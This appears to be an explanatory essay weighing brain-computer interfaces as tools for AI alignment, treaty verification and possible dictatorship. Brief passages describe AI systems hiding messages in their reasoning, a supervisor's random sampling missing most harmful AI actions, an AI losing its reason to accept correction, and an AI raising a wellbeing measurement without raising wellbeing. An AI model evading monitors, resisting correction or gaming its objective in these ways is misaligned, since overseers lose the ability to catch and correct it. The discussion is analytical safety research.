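Musk would presumably answer that he spent years warning people and nobody stopped. That is a fair defence of looking for a last resort, but a last resort has to work when people need it. They would need this one if developers had built a powerful AI and failed to align it, which is when the link is most dangerous.

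### Whether the person's values would survive

Another way to avoid this problem is to extend the brain itself rather than connect it to a separate AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed a brain-like extension, an idea from an earlier paper by Sotala and Harri Valpola, that might let someone keep their original values. Developers would not have to align a foreign system, because the extension would grow as part of a mind that already had human goals.

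This reply to Shulman comes closest to avoiding his dilemma, but it does so by replacing the merger with enhancement. It is also open to Bostrom's objection that anyone able to build such a part could build an AGI instead.

Sotala and Yampolskiy were themselves cautious about the idea, warning that even modest differences between the extension and the brain might lead people to adopt "cyborg values" unlike ordinary human ones. The concern came from Kevin Warwick, an engineer who experimented with implants in his own body. They also cited Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over so many of their skills to unconscious external modules that they ceased to experience anything.

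Competition makes these changes more likely. In Bostrom's scenario, the modules are so useful that people who adopt them outcompete those who don't. A careful person might choose a slow, brain-like extension that preserved their values and fall behind someone who chose a faster one that did not. Musk argues that people need to merge to keep up, so he cannot easily advise them to accept the slower device.

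Even if a merged human kept their values, other people might not be safe. niplav thinks a superintelligent human would be less dangerous than a superintelligent AI, but could still become "drunk with power" or fail to cope with discoveries that overturned their worldview.

The philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether there would still be a person to have values after a merger. Interviewed by Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she argues that if the self depends on a working brain, someone who replaces too much of their brain with microchips will die in the process. And if chips cannot support consciousness, even a merger that preserved the person's behaviour could end their conscious experience.

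### An AI that is only partly trustworthy

Shulman's dilemma covers only AI that developers can trust completely or not at all. Developers may well have something in between, such as an AI that usually does what they intend but sometimes makes serious mistakes or conceals what it is doing. Faster supervision could then be useful. niplav suggests that a person with a BCI might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and notice, for instance, if the AI tried to hide messages in it.

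Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its supervisor has time to check 100 at random. On average, the supervisor will catch one harmful action. An implant that doubled the supervisor's speed would raise the average to two, leaving eight uncaught. If the AI then took 2,000 actions a day with the same share of harmful ones, the supervisor would again catch only a tenth of them. Supervisors would do better if they knew where to look, but they could learn that from better monitoring software without surgery.

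This use is safer than a full merger because it does not need write access. The supervisor could watch a screen while the implant read their verdicts. But it still depends on an AI that accepts supervision, and niplav thinks developers should use fast oversight alongside a real solution to alignment, not instead of one. niplav also points out that implants would speed up the researchers who make AI more capable as well as those who try to make it safe, unless the company selling them favored the safety researchers.

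After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav raised an earlier estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but admitted to not having thought much about the number. niplav still expected other work, such as interpretability, to be more valuable.

Shulman also thought that enhancement could help modestly if it was available at scale before AGI, mainly by helping people make better early decisions, including how to align the first AGI systems. He doubted that much of it would arrive in time.

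## Narrower uses of brain implants that some safety researchers defend

Shulman doubted that much enhancement would arrive before AGI, but other critics of merging, the best known being Yudkowsky and Soares, think enhancement is worth a serious attempt. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they reject the idea that augmented people could keep pace with AI, but then write that "humanity should be augmenting humans". They hope that more intelligent people could find a way out of the danger from AI.

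### Enhancement before AGI

The blogger tsvibt, who works on amplifying human intelligence, writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that Yudkowsky mainly hopes enhanced people would solve alignment. Someone would first have to delay AGI, and Yudkowsky and Soares call augmentation "no substitute" for halting AI research.

This plan requires less of the technology than Musk's does. Enhanced people would have to outperform today's alignment researchers, but not AI. They also would not need a powerful AI as a partner, so the plan avoids Shulman's dilemma about whether to trust one.

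A sequence of posts that began on LessWrong on 27 May 2026 argues for using BCIs in this way. Its author thinks no existing approach to alignment will work on a superintelligence, and wants to create people three to six standard deviations beyond the most capable alive. That would be 45 to 90 IQ points above them, far outside the range where IQ scores mean anything. The author argues that a few exceptional people account for much of what gets done in research and politics, so a handful might be enough. One of them might negotiate a pause in AI development or find a mathematical definition of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

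The author's favourite method is sharing thoughts between people. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a later post in the sequence, proposes training a model first to learn how one person's brain responds to known sights and sensations from a virtual-reality headset and a suit that simulates touch, and then to predict what the person is about to say or write. A shared translation model would connect two such people, who would keep talking aloud so that each could correct what the other had received. The author expects the link to work better than speech after about four months.

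The author estimates that the method would have about a 45% chance of failing entirely even if engineers solved the hardware problems. The author gives a group of ten implanted people around a 30% chance of achieving a "pivotal act", an action big enough to end the danger from AI. The main hazard is psychosis, because signals from another mind could feel like hallucinations. The author is 75% confident that safeguards would prevent it at first and, if they did, 80% confident that it would not develop later. This implies a 60% chance (0.75 × 0.8) of avoiding psychosis, which is low for a plan that relies on these people's judgement.

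The evidence that the method would work is weak. A reader pointed out that one study the author relied on had only identified which of ten short phrases a person was about to speak, with 68% accuracy. The author admitted misreading the study and cited another, in which a device with 256 electrodes decoded speech from a 125,000-word vocabulary with about 76% accuracy. That is impressive, but turning brain activity into words is much easier than conveying an understanding of algebraic topology, which the author hopes to learn in a week instead of a year.

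Nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy adult much more intelligent. niplav suggests that BCIs might improve thinking as much as writing and computers did, but Shulman thought large gains would be difficult in adults because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development.

Adding connections inside a single brain might avoid this problem. In *Prosthetic connectivity*, tsvibt (2022) argues that evolution could not easily add wiring between distant brain areas, so artificial links between the areas that handle abstract thought might increase intelligence. This might take fewer channels than telepathy. The neuroscientists Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated that a typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere shares only about 6,200 nerve fibres, not far above the channel count of the largest current implants. But an electrode is a crude substitute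 for a nerve fibre, and the device would have to write to the brain as well as read from it.

### Teaching AI systems what people want

In 2021 Long suggested using brain recordings to train AI systems, which would not require making anyone more intelligent. His proposals need only devices that read brain activity, and he thought existing ones worn outside the skull might be good enough, though he did not know what resolution he would need. Most of the ideas came from conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and Long called them all very sketchy.

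The simplest use is to collect better feedback for training AI models. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a rating from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits. Someone reading an answer may also find it funny, disgusting or embarrassing, and a brain-computer interface might detect those reactions. A commenter imagined recording about 15 such scales at once, which no one could do by introspection. With ten levels on each scale, one reaction could carry up to about 50 bits (15 × 3.3), though the true figure would be lower because the scales overlap.

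Long also proposed training models to imitate brain activity along with language. A model trained only on text may learn to write sentences like a person's without reasoning as a person does. If it also had to predict the writer's brain activity, it might learn to reason more like the writer.

The most common idea is value learning, in which an AI infers what people care about. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, since someone who skips the gym may not care about fitness, or may care a great deal but be tired. Neural data might help tell these cases apart, but Long could not say how without a better account of how the brain represents values.

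Commenters raised several problems:

- Developers would have to work out what each signal meant, perhaps by showing people things known to disgust or amuse them and recording the response.
- Some of the relevant brain structures, such as the amygdala, lie deep in the brain, where devices outside the skull record poorly. One commenter suggested measuring facial expressions or skin conductance instead.
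- More data could make some AI designs less safe. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns a person's goals from their behaviour and accepts correction because it is unsure what they want. If brain data removed its uncertainty, it would lose its reason to accept correction. This would be dangerous if the AI was confident and wrong.

A further problem is deciding which reactions should count. A person may feel disgust at a video of surgery and still approve of the operation. *Cause Area*, a 2022 essay on steering the development of neurotechnology, suggests that brain imaging could distinguish moral judgements from motivated reasoning. It also considers including measured wellbeing in an AI's objective, but warns that the AI might learn to raise the measurement without improving wellbeing, for example by stimulating people's pleasure centres.

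The biggest obstacle is probably that cheaper data is available. Long listed video, pupil size and heart rate as other sources. The safety researchers he asked knew of no work using them, partly because there was still so much to learn from language. His proposals are nevertheless easier to test than enhancement. After a 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment, one commenter suggested checking whether signals of fear or disgust from many people, perhaps collected by smartwatches, were more trustworthy than feedback from another AI. Researchers could run that comparison with existing equipment.

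### Proving that leaders are keeping a treaty

Shulman rejected BCIs as a direct tool for alignment but saw another use for them in diplomacy. Countries that agree to slow AI development or give up a weapon have to worry that others will cheat. In 2020 he wrote that if BCIs became good enough at reading minds, leaders could prove that they had no secret weapons programmes or AGI projects and were not subverting a joint project to build AGI. He called this "potentially an enormous factor". In 2023 he gave the example of American and Chinese leaders each verifying that the other was telling the truth about an AGI treaty.

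Another commenter in 2020 imagined leaders declaring twice a day, under a lie detector, that they had never intended to break the treaty. The commenter thought Bostrom had suggested this first. *Cause Area* extends the idea to companies that control the hardware needed for AGI, which could sell only to customers who passed a test of their commitment not to build certain dangerous systems.

Shulman himself identified the main scientific difficulty, which is that complex thoughts differ from brain to brain, as Bostrom had also argued. Signals from the eyes arrive in the brain in much the same way in everyone, so researchers can match them to what a person sees. But a decoder of complex thoughts trained on one person may not work on another, so leaders would presumably have to help train the device meant to detect their lies, and might do so dishonestly.

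Recent progress has been in a different task, decoding inner speech, the silent words people use when they read or think to themselves. Ars Technica's *An inner-speech decoder reveals some mental privacy issues* (2025) reports that researchers at Stanford University built an implant that does this. Earlier speech implants generally required patients to try to speak. But a liar can recite a false statement silently as easily as aloud, so decoding the words does not reveal whether the person believes them.

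Even a perfect lie detector would reveal only what the leader knew. A government could hide a project from its own president, who would then pass the test. Inspectors might have to examine generals and laboratory directors as well, and all of them would have to agree.

### How far the hardware has to go

The 2026 sequence gives the clearest picture of how much implants would have to improve to be useful for enhancement. Its author counts about 1,000 channels on Neuralink's device, 1,600 on Paradromics' and 4,000 on one from Precision Neuroscience. The author wants a few hundred million, so that an implant can communicate with the brain in its own terms. Merge Labs appears to be aiming for that range, but the author thinks its technology is at least ten years away with massive help from AI, and about 30 without it.

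Past progress suggests a longer wait. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Going from 1,000 channels to 100 million would take about 17 doublings, or roughly 120 years at that rate. If the number doubled twice as fast, it would still take about 60 years. To reach 100 million in ten years, the number would have to double about every seven months.

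This is only a rough guide, because the number of channels can differ from the number of neurons recorded. One electrode may pick up several neurons or none. The trend also reflects what researchers were trying to build. A device that moves a cursor does not need millions of channels, and extra channels make it more expensive and harder to get approved. A company focused on enhancement might move faster, but most of the field has medical aims. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), for example, argues for AI-driven neural interfaces in supervised clinical use and sets aside "speculative enhancement".

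Today's electrodes also destroy too many neurons to be used on that scale. Markus Meister, who co-wrote the study of human thinking speed, proposed a "butcher number", the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. A participant in the 2023 workshop discussion put it at about 200 for the Utah array, a widely used implant. At that rate, recording 100 million neurons would destroy 20 billion, about a fifth of the neurons in the brain. Even at 2.5, the figure given for a finer research probe, it would destroy 250 million.

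The 2026 author expects that this many connections would require fibre-optic cables through the skull, an external power supply and probably liquid cooling. Regulators would be unlikely to approve such an implant for healthy people, and the author concedes that wanting to solve alignment "is not yet a medical indication".

AI could speed up the development of brain implants by designing better materials and decoders. It would help less with surgery and long-term safety trials, which take time however good the design is. An AI that could make a century's progress in neurotechnology in a few years would probably be close to AGI already, leaving enhanced people little time to work on alignment.

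*We have to Upgrade*, the 2023 LessWrong post to which Shulman was replying, estimated that people were about 15 years from being able to upgrade their minds and six from losing control of AI. One commenter saw essentially no chance of upgrades within 15 years, arguing that even one that already worked in chimpanzees would take that long to adapt and test in people. Another, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI, thought it would be easier to delay AI than to speed up enhancement. These views support Yudkowsky and Soares's insistence on a halt, but the halt might have to last for decades.

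### Helping AI developers too

One objection is that enhanced people might choose to build more powerful AI. tsvibt takes this seriously but expects enhancement to reduce the risk overall. One argument for this view is a reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not make them safer from AI, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be ideal, then making people more intelligent would probably help. The first premise is open to doubt, because less intelligent people might build AI more slowly.

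A better argument is that safe AI needs more new ideas than dangerous AI. Developers can improve a powerful system by trial and error, but tsvibt thinks they will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, so they have to understand the problem in advance. tsvibt also expects more intelligent developers to see the danger more clearly, and ordinary developers to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly more capable than they are. These claims are plausible, but intelligent people already disagree about the danger, and many of them work at AI companies.

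Brain data could help AI developers. Allan McCay, Michael Bain and Avinash Singh (2026) describe a hypothesis called the "neural democratisation of AI". Under this hypothesis, neurotechnology would help scientists build better models of the brain, which AI researchers could use to design systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then afford to build frontier AI, which would make it harder to regulate. Their early evidence includes a 2026 study in which EEG, a recording of brain activity from the scalp, improved a language model's performance by changing which words it weighted most heavily. They leave open whether designs inspired by the brain might also be safer.

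This risk is probably smaller than it looked a few years ago, because AI has advanced very quickly with little help from brain data. It would matter more during a halt on large training runs, because a cheaper way to build powerful systems would make the halt harder to enforce. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to happen during such a halt.

### Mind-reading and dictatorship

Brain implants that can help verify a treaty can also be used to expose dissidents. In 2020 the writer Rafferty argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that brain-computer interfaces could make dictatorship permanent. A government that could read its citizens' brains could find opponents before they acted. If it could also alter brain activity, it could punish disloyal thoughts with pain or prevent people from feeling anger at the state. Nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion. Democracies would still sometimes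 collapse, but dictatorships would no longer fall, so the number of free countries would shrink over time.

Rafferty estimated the risk for the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities:

| Step | Rafferty's cautious estimate |
|---|---|
| Someone develops and popularises the necessary BCIs | 70% |
| Some governments use them to control their populations | 30% |
| This kind of rule spreads worldwide | 5% |
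| It reaches nearly everyone | 90% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% |

The result is about 0.85%. The economist Bryan Caplan had put the risk of lasting global totalitarianism at 5% over a thousand years, or about 0.5% per century, so Rafferty concluded that BCIs would nearly double that risk. Rafferty acknowledged that the numbers are guesses, and a less cautious set of guesses gave 5.4%.

Shulman replied that AGI would probably arrive before such thorough mind-reading and control, which would require difficult experiments on living brains, so he thought the 70% was too high. He also thought free societies could use the technology to protect themselves, for example by using BCIs to verify their security forces' oaths to uphold the constitution. But he thought 5% was too low for worldwide spread, because a state ahead in AI could outgrow its rivals without conquering them.

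If Shulman is right that AGI will come before mind-reading, his treaty proposal has a problem, because leaders would need the lie detector before AGI existed to agree not to race towards it. A device that read only a few specific intentions might come sooner than full mind-reading, but it might also come soon enough to help a dictator.

Decker argues in *no we should not develop telepathy* that a dictator would only have to scan the people with weapons, not implant a whole population, because authoritarian governments can already suppress ordinary citizens and fall mainly when their security forces refuse to shoot. A device that could only read from the brain would be enough. Decker was writing about Conduit, a company trying to read thoughts without surgery.

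One reader replied that reliable lie detection could free innocent prisoners, and that the US Constitution already limits searches and forced self-incrimination. Those protections would not help an army officer in a country where the ruler controls the courts.
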